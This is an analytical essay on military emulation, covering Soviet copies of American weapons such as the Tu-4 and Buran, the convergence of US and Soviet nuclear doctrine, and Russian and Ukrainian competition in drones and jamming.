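- **Knowledge that a state can read or buy.** Manuals, instructors, licences or machine tools carry most of what the follower needs. Germany could make a battleship largely with what its industry already knew, whereas China had to learn by trial how to make a stealth fighter's engine.

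A frightened government can find money quickly and dismiss obstructive generals, but it can do much less to shorten the years that engineers and pilots need to gain experience. Threat should therefore affect when a state starts to copy more than how soon it succeeds.

Even a state that meets all five conditions may not copy. During the Cold War, West Germany and Japan faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union and had the money, scientists and industry to build nuclear weapons. They instead accepted American protection and treaty commitments not to build the bomb. Their restraint suggests that a state copies a dangerous rival most readily when it has no powerful ally to protect it.

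## What did the Soviet Union copy from the United States, and what did it gain?

After 1945 the Soviet Union had no stronger ally to protect it from the United States, and its engineers spent more than forty years studying American machines. They copied some part by part, and for others they took the general idea and redesigned the rest.

### The bomber Stalin ordered

The Tu-4 bomber was the most literal copy, reproducing the American B-29. The Soviet air force finished the war against Germany with as many as 15,000 aircraft, but only about 32 were usable four-engined bombers. The United States had refused Soviet requests for the B-29, its most advanced long-range bomber, but in 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok during the American air campaign against Japan. The Soviet Union, which was still at peace with Japan, kept them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made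 in the U.S.S.R*, Stalin ordered an exact copy in June 1945 and cancelled Samolet 64, a bomber Andrei Tupolev was already designing.

Tupolev thought copying was foolish because he expected his own aircraft, Samolet 64, to fly farther and carry more. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Tu-4 BULL* gives Samolet 64 a planned range of 6,500 km with four tonnes of bombs, whereas the Tu-4 managed 5,400 km with three. But planned figures are usually optimistic, and the B-29 already flew. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Samolet 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Stalin also insisted on an exact copy because one change would force others. Gilli and Gilli later described the same difficulty with complex weapons.

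Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, grounded a second for reference and kept the third flying. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings. About 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes took part. Each ministry involved had to name an official, often a deputy minister, to explain any late or faulty part to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief.

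The aluminium skin was hard to copy because American mills worked in inches. The standard sheet on the B-29 was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, which Soviet plants could not produce. Using 1.8-millimetre sheet everywhere would have made the skin about 13% heavier, while much thinner sheet would have weakened the aircraft. The engineers therefore worked out how much strength each section needed and varied the thickness between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. The finished bomber weighed only about 1% more than a B-29.

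Soviet engineers departed from the B-29's design where Soviet industry had a good substitute. The Tu-4 used a Soviet engine descended from American Wright engines that Soviet factories had built under licence, and it carried 23-millimetre cannon instead of machine guns. But the engineers did reproduce the electronic system that let gunners aim the turrets remotely, which Western observers had thought they could not do. They could not make large enough tyres, so Soviet agents bought some in the West as war surplus.

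The team also copied a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint. Leonid Kerber, who worked on the project, said these details kept Beria's police from accusing the designers of disobeying Stalin. The patch is strong evidence of copying because no design problem calls for one. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that both bombers suffered engine fires, but this is weaker evidence because their engines were different designs with a common ancestry.

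The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, less than two years after Stalin's order, and Soviet factories had built 847 by 1952. In October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test. It was a poor weapon against the United States because it could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. It was also soon out of date. The American B-47 jet bomber first flew seven months after the Tu-4, and American losses of B-29s in Korea showed how vulnerable propeller bombers had become. Soviet jets began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954.

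The more lasting gain was probably to Soviet industry. Factories that had built simple aircraft with largely unskilled workers learned to make new alloys, plastics and electronics to strict standards. Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's system for managing suppliers in the Soviet space programme. Nobody can say how soon Samolet 64 would have been ready, but it would have needed much of the same equipment, so designing the airframe at home would not have spared the factories much of this work.

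### A missile, a family of computers and a shuttle

The Sidewinder is a short-range American missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. In 1958 a Taiwanese pilot reportedly hit a Chinese fighter with one that failed to explode, and China later gave it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, according to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024). Soviet engineers copied its modular construction, its steering and its small heat-seeking head, which contained a gyroscope. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, one of the engineers, called the American missile "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". They had little reason to change much at first, because it was simpler than their own missiles and worked better.

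Soviet officials chose to copy an American computer even though Soviet engineers had developed a good, fast machine of their own, the BESM-6, in the 1960s. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) argues that the BESM-6 persuaded officials that Soviet technology could come close to the Western state of the art but not get beyond it. They decided to clone a proven design that suited mass production, and hoped to have 35,000 machines working across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. They chose IBM's System/360, introduced in 1964 as a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet version was called the ES series, or Ryad.

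Soviet engineers mainly copied IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that software depends on. According to a participant's history published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, they already knew all of IBM's supposed novelties except the eight-bit byte, a standard unit of data, which they adopted so that their machines could exchange information with IBM's. They and their partners in Eastern Europe still had to design the machines around components they could make themselves. *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a CIA paper, judged the project at least three years behind schedule. By the time the first ES machines reached users in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the System/370.

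The Soviet shuttle Buran is the best evidence that fear could drive the copying. Soviet researchers could not understand why the United States wanted a reusable spacecraft. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the leading Soviet space research institute, recalled that the Americans had been launching less than 150 tons a year and now planned to launch 1,770. His institute calculated that the shuttle would save no money, so he concluded that it had a military purpose, perhaps testing laser weapons in orbit. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* recounts that six Soviet institutes found in 1974 that a similar system made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. The government approved one anyway on 17 February 1976. The decree set the aim of countering the "likely adversary" in space and specified a payload of 30 tons, almost the same as the American shuttle's 29.

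A report warning that the shuttle could dive from orbit and bomb Moscow cannot have caused this decision, although veterans of the programme often said it did. The head of the institute that wrote the report signed it on 24 March, five weeks after the decree. The report may still have strengthened the leaders' resolve.

Soviet engineers obtained American shuttle specifications and copied the orbiter's outward shape, but they used a different launch system. The American shuttle carried its own main engines, while Buran rode on a separate rocket, the Energia, which could also launch other cargoes (*Soviet Buran Space Shuttle*). Buran made one flight, without a crew, in November 1988, and the programme ended in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet researchers had been right about the economics. The American shuttle flew just over 130 missions in thirty years, although its planners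 had spoken of 60 a year, so the Soviet Union had copied an expensive mistake.

### Wish lists and spies

By the 1970s the Soviet government had a permanent system for collecting Western technology. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials), which coordinated weapons development, also managed this system. The fullest public description of this system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which the US government released to win support for tighter export controls.

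Design bureaus in twelve industries told the VPK which documents or machines they wanted. The VPK turned their requests into lists that gave each item's priority, likely source, spending limit and the agency that should get it. In the mid-1970s, for example, three ministries asked for memory components for a cruise missile's computer, with the highest priority and a limit of 170,000 rubles. The collectors included the KGB, military intelligence, the East European secret services, the trade ministry and the Academy of Sciences. The ministries evaluated what they received. Each year the VPK reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee how many requests the collectors had satisfied and how many rubles this had saved.

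The collectors brought in about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year, and met roughly a third of the requests. About 90% of the documents were unclassified, and NASA's publications were the most important open source on aerospace. Soviet designers used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents. A separate programme bought or smuggled factory equipment in bulk, including more than 2,500 major machines for making microchips. American analysts thought this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the West's lead in microelectronics from ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985.

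### How far to trust the figures

The report's most quoted claim is that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. Most of these benefits were modest. Western material changed the technical approach of about a hundred projects a year and prompted several hundred new ones. More than a thousand projects could shorten or skip a stage of research. For several thousand, the benefit was a higher technical level, a vague category that could cover almost any improvement. The listed beneficiaries include the BESM-6 computer and the T-64, T-72 and T-80 tanks, although the report also rates Soviet tank technology as equal to the West's or slightly better.

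The report gives 500 million rubles as the amount the VPK set aside each year to buy Western items. Grier (1985), in *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons*, a newspaper story about the report's release, seems to have misread this as the Soviet Union's annual saving. The report gives savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs for 1976 to 1980, an average of 280 million a year, and about 400 million in 1980 from only part of that year's acquisitions.

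If the VPK had spent its whole fund, it would have paid 2.5 billion rubles over five years to save 1.4 billion. It probably spent much less, since most requests went unfilled. The savings figure excludes capital costs and the military value of better weapons.

Converting the rubles into dollars adds more uncertainty, because the report values a ruble at about $2.80 for the fund and about $1.60 for the savings. Before the report appeared, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) cited an estimate that Western technology had saved Moscow far more than $100 billion in military research. Even at the higher exchange rate, saving that much at the pace the VPK recorded for 1976 to 1980 would have taken well over a century.

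People on both sides had reasons to exaggerate. According to the report, Soviet managers inflated savings to make themselves look important, though it still describes the totals as conservative. In Washington, Pentagon officials wanted stricter export controls than the Commerce Department did. The report does not name the agency that wrote it, but Robert Gates, who was in charge of analysis at the CIA, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that it was his agency.

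The figures nevertheless seem to come from genuine Soviet records, many of which Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, passed to French intelligence in the early 1980s. They are good evidence of what Soviet designers wanted, who collected it and how much they spent, because officials needed accurate lists to do their jobs. They are much weaker evidence of what the designers would have achieved without help, which neither the ministries nor the CIA could observe.

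The report also found, though its publicists did not stress it, that Western documents could cut the research stage of a project by two to five years, but the basic time the Soviet Union needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same. If this is right, the military benefited more from getting better weapons than from getting them sooner.

### Soviet originals and American borrowing

Soviet engineers did some of their best work without an American model. They built the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which launched the first satellite in 1957. The National Space Society notes that the R-7 and the Vostok, Voskhod and Soyuz spacecraft were all original designs. In 1985 the Pentagon considered the Soviet Union the world leader in chemical warfare and in some kinds of laser research.

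The Americans also borrowed from the Soviets. In the 1970s they learned about the radio-frequency quadrupole, a device that helps focus particle beams, from openly published Soviet papers. Grier reports that the device benefited the American missile-defence programme. Soviet journals then stopped publishing on the subject, which Pentagon officials took as a sign that the Soviet government had recognised its military value.

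The best-known American borrowing from the Soviet Union is in military thought, though it is harder to prove. In the 1920s Soviet officers, above all Aleksandr Svechin, developed the idea of operational art, the planning of campaigns that connect individual battles to the aims of a war. The US Army's main manual, *FM 100-5*, first recognised an operational level of war between tactics and strategy in its 1982 edition. By then American officers had spent years studying how Soviet armies would attack Western Europe in successive waves. The 1986 edition adopted the term "operational art", a literal translation of the Russian.

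But the Americans were also reading about the German army, which had a long tradition of thinking about operations. The strategist Edward Luttwak, who urged the Americans to adopt the concept in the early 1980s, relied heavily on German examples. Soviet influence was probably real, but it was one of several. The Americans also did not copy the Soviet style of command. Their manual told junior commanders to use their initiative and gave them much more freedom than Soviet doctrine did.

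### Time saved, and a place behind the leader

If the leader introduces a new generation of equipment every G years and the follower needs D years to copy each one after it appears, the follower has up-to-date equipment for only G − D years in each cycle, and never if D is larger than G.

| American original | Soviet counterpart | Delay (D) | Next American generation | Years level with the leader |
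|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29, in combat 1944 | Tu-4, in service 1949 | 5 years | B-47 jet bomber, 1951 | 2 |
| Sidewinder, 1956 | K-13, 1960 | 4 years | Improved Sidewinder, about 1965 | 5 |
| System/360, delivered 1965 | ES series, about 1972 | 7 years | System/370, 1971 | None |

The dates are approximate, and equipment can remain useful after the leader has replaced it. A Tu-4, for example, could still have bombed Western Europe in 1952. The table also doesn't show what the Soviet Union would have had without copying. For bombers, that would have been very little for several years.

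The drawbacks of copying were greatest in electronics. Soviet chip makers reproduced Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept its part number, and they used the copy in many military systems. The 1985 report warned that this method might soon run into problems, because copying more complex chips would require engineers to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing process. That would take better Western equipment and much more time for each chip, so the gap with the West would widen. The report concluded that the Soviet Union could keep its weapons adequate by itself but depended on the West for innovation.

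The missile engineers escaped this dependence because they understood why the Sidewinder worked and could design something better. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had the R-73, a short-range missile that a pilot could aim by turning his head. After German reunification in 1990, Western pilots tested it on former East German fighters and found it better in close combat than their Sidewinders of the time. The ES computers, however, had to run IBM's software, so each new IBM model gave their designers more to copy. By the mid-1970s the VPK's wish list included the manuals for the System/370.

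## Did American and Soviet nuclear doctrine become alike?

Soviet engineers could copy an American missile without sharing American ideas about when to fire it. Nuclear doctrine, which covers deterring a war as well as fighting one, is therefore a harder test of neorealism than weapons are. The United States and the Soviet Union had hostile ideologies and very different governments. But from the early 1960s each had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour, and neither had a reliable defence against them. Neorealists would expect this shared danger to shape doctrine more than the differences did.

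### Vulnerability, counterforce and warning

Two states are mutually vulnerable if each could absorb the other's best attack and still destroy the attacker in reply. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the victim's. The victim would still have 100, enough to ruin any country, so the attacker would gain nothing by striking first. *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) summarises the view of scholars, including Waltz, that mutual vulnerability leaves the military balance in stalemate and makes further competition pointless.

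Waltz's work therefore gives neorealists two expectations. His theory of competition implies that rivals will match each other's weapons, but his view of nuclear weapons implies that they can stop once both can retaliate. Milne (2017) describes a similar choice, in which a state can either accept vulnerability and keep only the forces it needs for retaliation, or reject vulnerability and look for ways to make a nuclear war more tolerable.

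Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's weapons and command posts instead of its cities. If it works well enough, it ends mutual vulnerability, because the victim has too little left to retaliate with. It depends on accuracy, since both superpowers kept most of their land-based missiles in silos, underground concrete tubes that only a close explosion will disable. American analysts often compared forces with the formula

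N × Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

where N is the number of warheads, Y is the explosive power of each, and CEP (circular error probable) is the distance from the target within which half of them land. Halving the miss distance multiplies the score by four. To get the same gain from bigger explosions, a planner would need warheads eight times as powerful. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a thesis based on interviews with more than twenty former Soviet officers, officials and scientists, reports that Soviet planners also combined number, power and accuracy. By the early 1980s they calculated that greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal.

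A state that fears losing its missiles can also fire them sooner. Launch on warning means firing when radars or satellites detect an attack, while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. Pre-emption means firing even earlier, when a government believes the enemy is about to attack. Both save missiles but make it more likely that a false alarm will start a war.

### The case that shared danger made doctrine alike

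The two arsenals came to contain the same kinds of weapon, including bombers, land-based missiles, missile submarines, and missiles carrying several warheads that could hit separate targets. The United States had most of these first. Almost all the Soviet officials Hines interviewed said their new systems were mainly a reaction to American ones, including multiple warheads, cruise missiles and early-warning systems. The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any city in Western Europe, was an exception.

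Soviet doctrine changed as the missiles improved. In the early 1960s crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and two or three more to attach its warhead. A commander who waited for an American attack would have had few missiles left to fire. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on doctrine to the Soviet General Staff, told Hines that planners relied on pre-emption for this reason. By the mid-1970s crews could launch in about a minute, and an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Soviet planners then began to prefer launching on warning, and Brezhnev renounced pre-emption around 1980. The Americans already had the option of launching on warning, because their solid-fuel missiles had been able to launch within minutes since 1962.

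This sequence supports the neorealist view that a state's situation shapes its plans. It is weaker evidence of emulation, because Soviet planners based their arguments on their own launch times and silo tests. They would have wanted faster missiles even if the Americans had never planned to launch on warning, as long as American missiles could destroy theirs on the ground.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each side to two small areas of missile defence, later reduced to one. They also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. The treaty left each country's cities open to the other's missiles, and many Americans took this as a sign that Moscow had accepted mutual vulnerability.

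But Washington had not fully accepted it either, according to Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed*. Green reviewed about 20,000 pages of American archives and concluded that officials in the 1970s used arms control to limit the number of weapons and shift the arms race to technology, where the United States was stronger. In one conversation Green found, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because "they increase the problems of verification". Charles Glaser, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, thinks Green exaggerates how fragile the nuclear balance was and underrates the military's influence on arms control. Even so, the two governments may have signed the same treaties for opposing reasons.

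### The case for two strategic cultures

While the treaties were making the superpowers look alike, several American specialists argued that the two countries still thought very differently. They developed the idea of strategic culture, meaning a nation's lasting habits of thought about force, which shape how it plans for war. Skak's *Russian Strategic Culture* traces the idea to Nathan Leites's Cold War studies of the Soviet Politburo and notes that scholars now use it to challenge neorealism.

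The term "strategic culture" comes from *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (Snyder, 1977), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. American officials were then planning for limited nuclear war, in which each side would fire a few weapons, spare the other's cities and bargain between strikes. Snyder argued that this approach conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not show the restraint the Americans were counting on. He cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that beliefs could slowly change with technology, and that the pressures of a crisis might outweigh doctrine.

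Fritz Ermarth, a government analyst, argued against the idea of convergence in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* (1978). He complained that Americans had uncritically assumed that Soviet thinking was similar to theirs or becoming so. He suspected they did so because American strategy had grown out of the natural sciences, whose truths are the same in every country, whereas strategy is more like politics. In his account, most American leaders thought an all-out nuclear war would leave no meaningful winner. The Soviet leadership argued over the question under Khrushchev and concluded that survival and some form of victory had to be possible. Otherwise a human invention could overturn the course of history that Marxism predicted, and soldiers who thought war was hopeless might stop preparing for it.

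In 1976 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led Team B, a panel of outsiders whom the CIA's director had invited to write a rival estimate of Soviet aims. It reached a starker conclusion, that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that Pipes, who had published an article to the same effect that July, expected the Soviets to be ahead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982. But in a letter to the New York Review of Books, Pipes (1979) wrote that Soviet leaders hoped to reach their goals without a military confrontation. Barlow (1981), in *Soviet Damage-Denial*, called the view that Moscow thought nuclear war winnable the "most prevalent school of thought".

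Colin Gray, a British-born strategist, argued in a 1981 essay on "national style" that American planners also had habits formed by their country's geography and history. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) applies the idea to the mid-1950s, when Soviet planners concentrated on the threat of another invasion like Germany's in 1941 and were much less interested than the Americans in threatening the enemy's homeland. One would expect this of a land power facing a sea power, but the Soviet Union also had few bombers that could reach the United States and return, which gave its planners a practical reason to think about Europe.

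### What Soviet officials said afterwards

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) made public a 1995 study for the Pentagon in which Hines and two colleagues also used the interviews. The interviews support the culture theorists on mutual vulnerability, which Danilevich said the Soviet Union never regarded as desirable. Soviet planners thought the nuclear balance was inherently unstable because one side was always moving ahead, so they tried to gain superiority. Hines found little support among the planners for the argument of Raymond Garthoff, an American who had taken part in the arms talks, that Soviet leaders considered mutual deterrence basically stable. Garthoff had relied mostly on published sources and conversations with Soviet diplomats.

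The interviews contradict Pipes's claim that the Soviet Union thought it could win a nuclear war. In 1968 the leading missile research institute told the Defence Ministry that the country could not win one even if it struck first. In 1972 Brezhnev took part in an exercise that began with a simulated American attack. In the scenario, the attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. When officers asked Brezhnev to press a button that would launch a practice missile in reply, he trembled and repeatedly asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether this was definitely an exercise.

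Officials never circulated the study behind the exercise, and later models assumed that more warheads would fail, which made the results look less terrible. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, said that the state had to keep up the official belief in victory for ideological reasons. Ermarth was therefore largely right about why the belief survived, but Pipes was wrong to think that Soviet leaders planned on winning. The leaders did prepare to survive a nuclear war, with shelters and stocks of food.

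Burr and Savranskaya warn that memories fade and people remember selectively. After the Cold War, the interviewees also had reasons to present themselves as prudent. But the interviewees' main claims agree with older documents, including lectures at the Soviet General Staff academy that an Afghan colonel copied in the early 1970s.

### Each side expected the other to strike first

Almost all the former Soviet officials said they had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Part of their evidence was the layout of American missile fields. In the mid-1960s Soviet scientists set off buried explosives near missiles in real silos and found that a nuclear explosion at ground level would probably disable any silo within a kilometre. Satellite photographs showed that American silos were thinly covered and fairly close together. The General Staff assumed the Americans also knew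 these silos were vulnerable, and concluded that missiles so easy to destroy could only be meant for firing first.

The Americans, by contrast, planned mostly to explode warheads in the air and counted a silo as destroyed only if satellites could see the damage, so they thought their own silos were safer than Moscow did. American analysts in turn misread the shorter Soviet launch times as preparation for pre-emption, although Soviet planners mainly wanted to be able to retaliate. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s led the United States to begin a massive build-up of its own, although the danger to American missiles was much smaller than Washington feared.

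Soviet planners had more reason to worry than Americans realised. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a senior missile expert, calculated that after a full American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles, and the rocket forces' own institute put the figure at 10%. The Soviet Union had roughly 1,400 land-based missiles in the 1980s, so it could have launched between 28 and 140. Even 28 missiles with several warheads each could have destroyed dozens of American cities. But the Soviet leadership could not be sure that the order to fire would get through. Engineers therefore designed a system nicknamed Dead Hand, which would send launch orders automatically if an attack killed the leaders. Former officials disagree about whether it ever went fully into service.

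Green and Austin Long examine Soviet fears of American counterforce in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017). They argue that Soviet officials doubted their country's ability to retaliate and so never treated mutual vulnerability as settled. Their evidence fits a neorealist account of the arms race better than it fits Waltz's belief that nuclear weapons had made the race pointless. Both states kept competing because neither was sure the stalemate would hold.

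### What Washington said and what it planned

Team B unfairly compared Soviet military plans with American public statements. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, at first promised to aim at Soviet forces rather than cities. He later told Congress that the United States could deter an attack if it was able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He used this standard, called assured destruction, to show Congress how many weapons were enough, not to instruct officers where to aim them.

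American officers aimed many of their nuclear weapons at Soviet forces. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the first American plan for a coordinated nuclear war, drawn up for 1962, had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. It offered 16 options, depending on how much warning there was. Its successor, which shaped American planning until the mid-1970s, included a pre-emptive attack if there was "unequivocal strategic warning" of a communist attack.

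Ermarth noticed part of this in 1978. American officials could tell the public that they did not want weapons able to destroy Soviet silos, while engineers sought the accuracy to do it and war planners made silos high-priority targets. The superpowers look much more alike when their war plans are compared than when Soviet manuals are compared with American speeches. Both planned to hit the other's forces and kept pre-emption as an option.

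### Can culture explain everything?

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Thinking about Strategic Culture* (1995) that the early theorists of strategic culture had made the idea impossible to test, because they defined a state's culture to include its behaviour and then used the culture to explain that behaviour. He proposed first identifying a culture from its texts, as a ranked list of preferences, and then checking whether leaders acted on it.

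Many American analysts inferred from the size of the Soviet missile force that Moscow had a doctrine of fighting and winning a nuclear war, and then cited the doctrine to explain the force. The former officials instead told Hines that arms factories produced more missiles than the General Staff had asked for, because managers wanted to keep production going. In 1969 Soviet leaders had to choose between two new land-based missiles, and Brezhnev approved both. Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the Pentagon study, was not persuaded that industry mattered so much. But if the officials' explanation is even partly right, the number of missiles is weak evidence of Soviet beliefs.

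The definition of strategic culture matters a good deal here, because if whatever a state does is part of its culture, no amount of convergence could count against a cultural explanation. Gray, in *Strategic culture as context*, defended the early theorists, holding that culture surrounds behaviour and that nobody can separate the two cleanly. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) similarly calls the definition "a burning issue for theory builders" but otherwise of no great significance.

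Soviet doctrine is also difficult to explain by culture because Soviet leaders disagreed about it. Grechko wanted many missiles and a plan to fire first, because he did not want to wait for an attack as the country had in 1941. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted fewer, better-protected missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed even launch on warning. These men shared a history and an ideology but reached different conclusions, so Soviet culture may have influenced the terms of their argument but did not settle it. In 1969 the leadership endorsed Keldysh's principles.

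### Forces, plans, declarations and beliefs

American and Soviet forces converged most clearly in size. In the early 1960s the United States had several times as many weapons that could reach the other side. By September 1990, under the counting rules of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), the two countries' totals were within 3% of each other.

| Warheads on | United States | Soviet Union |
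|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 2,450 (23%) | 6,612 (64%) |
| Submarine missiles | 5,760 (55%) | 2,804 (27%) |
| Bombers | 2,353 (22%) | 855 (8%) |
| Total | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The United States and the Soviet Union matched each other's overall nuclear strength but relied on quite different mixes of weapons. Land-based missiles were cheaper for the Soviet Union, and its geography made submarines harder to deploy.

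War plans also grew closer, except on limited war. From the mid-1970s, American planners prepared small nuclear strikes meant to keep a war from spreading. The Soviet General Staff began studying the idea in 1976, and Danilevich described one package of six missiles aimed at Europe and two at the United States. But the political leadership never adopted the idea as doctrine, and missile force officers said they had neither planned nor practised such strikes. Warner (1989), in *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*, also found that the Soviets rejected the idea of a highly limited nuclear war. Snyder's prediction has therefore proved more accurate than Pipes's.

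On one point the Americans moved towards what they thought was the Soviet position. In a television interview for WGBH, a member of Team B said that President Carter issued a new targeting directive, PD-59, in 1980 because his own advisers had also concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. PD-59 put more emphasis on threatening the Soviet leadership and its forces. Soviet officials took it as a plan to kill them in a surprise attack. If Hines's interviewees were honest, Soviet leaders did not have the confidence in victory that the Americans were responding to.

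Declared doctrine moved closer too, mostly because Moscow changed its language. Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable". Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* recounts that in 1982 he promised the United Nations that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. The United States refused to make the same promise because it relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet armies. In 1985 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

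The two sides' beliefs converged least. Leaders in both countries dreaded nuclear war and suspected the other of planning to start one, but they did not come to agree on what would make them safe. American officials spoke of strategic stability, a balance in which neither side has reason to strike first or build more. Ermarth had found the concept almost absent from Soviet writing. By the 1980s Soviet negotiators were using the phrase too, but *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the START talks, argues that the two governments meant different things by it and that the 1991 treaty embodied the American version. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2016 that Russian thinking about nuclear weapons was still very different from that of the United States and its allies.

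## How fast do Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones and jamming?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have adopted each other's drones and jammers within months, whereas the Soviet Union took about five years to put its copy of the B-29 into service. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers learn within days whether a new weapon works, and both armies collect the wreckage. American and Soviet planners, by contrast, could misjudge each other for decades because they never had to carry out their nuclear plans. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues that technological competition now defines the war more than territorial gains do (Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*).

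### How jamming stops a drone

The typical small attack drone of this war is the first-person-view drone, or FPV. It has four rotors, a camera and an explosive charge, and its pilot sees through the camera. *Russia's Changes in the Conduct of War Based on Lessons from Ukraine* (Andreika, 2025), a study by a Lithuanian colonel, reports that an FPV costs about $500 and in its basic form can hit targets 5 to 10 km away. One radio link carries the pilot's commands and another returns the video. Larger drones may also use satellite signals to find their position, or connect to distant operators through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network.

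A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses so that the drone's receiver can't make out the real signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares the pilot's signal to an Eminem song playing from a speaker. His unit can drown it out with a bigger speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that nobody can follow the words. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one, such as a wrong position or a command that seems to come from the pilot.

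Jammers also disable friendly drones, because units often switch them on without warning their neighbours. Andreika estimates that jamming stopped 60 to 80% of the FPV drones that both sides flew in 2024.

### Cheap drones and light jammers

In spring 2022 Ukrainian soldiers began using commercial Chinese DJI Mavic camera drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes the exchange that followed. Russia deployed powerful truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn the Ukrainians had restored their drones' range with signal amplifiers and remote antennas. In early 2023 first-person-view (FPV) drones appeared that could strike targets directly. That August, short of artillery shells, Ukraine began to mass-produce FPVs.

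Russian volunteers were also building FPVs, but military bloggers complained that the drones performed badly and that one supplier dominated the market. A Russian air force training centre published an FPV manual in the last quarter of 2023. The defence ministry announced its first drone company with FPV crews in January 2024 and began funding small manufacturers in April. Andreika thinks the Russians probably copied their four-person crew from Ukraine, with a senior member, a pilot, an explosives specialist and a reconnaissance drone operator. The crew structure is better evidence of copying than the drones themselves, because both sides build their drones largely from Chinese parts.

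Russia entered the war with sophisticated truck-mounted jammers, but it had too few to cover the front, and Ukrainian artillery targeted them. By mid-2023 Ukrainian troops were using small jammers that protected a single vehicle or trench, while the Russian army was still experimenting with them. The Russian defence ministry issued instructions for mounting jammers on vehicles by the end of October. By late 2024 Russian units were receiving 5,000 light anti-drone devices a month, according to a Russian news report about the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, cited by Andreika.

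Once Russian jammers covered the common commercial frequencies, Ukrainian pilots moved to rarer ones. The Russians found these and updated their jammers, and the Ukrainians then began hopping between frequencies. Some Russian units set their drones to Ukrainian frequencies, so the Ukrainians disabled their own drones when they tried to jam the Russian ones.

### Fibre-optic control

Russia's most successful answer to jamming was the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The idea dates back at least to the Cold War, when the American TOW anti-tank missile also trailed a wire. The spool makes the drone heavier and slower, and the discarded fibre glints in sunlight and can lead the enemy to the pilot.

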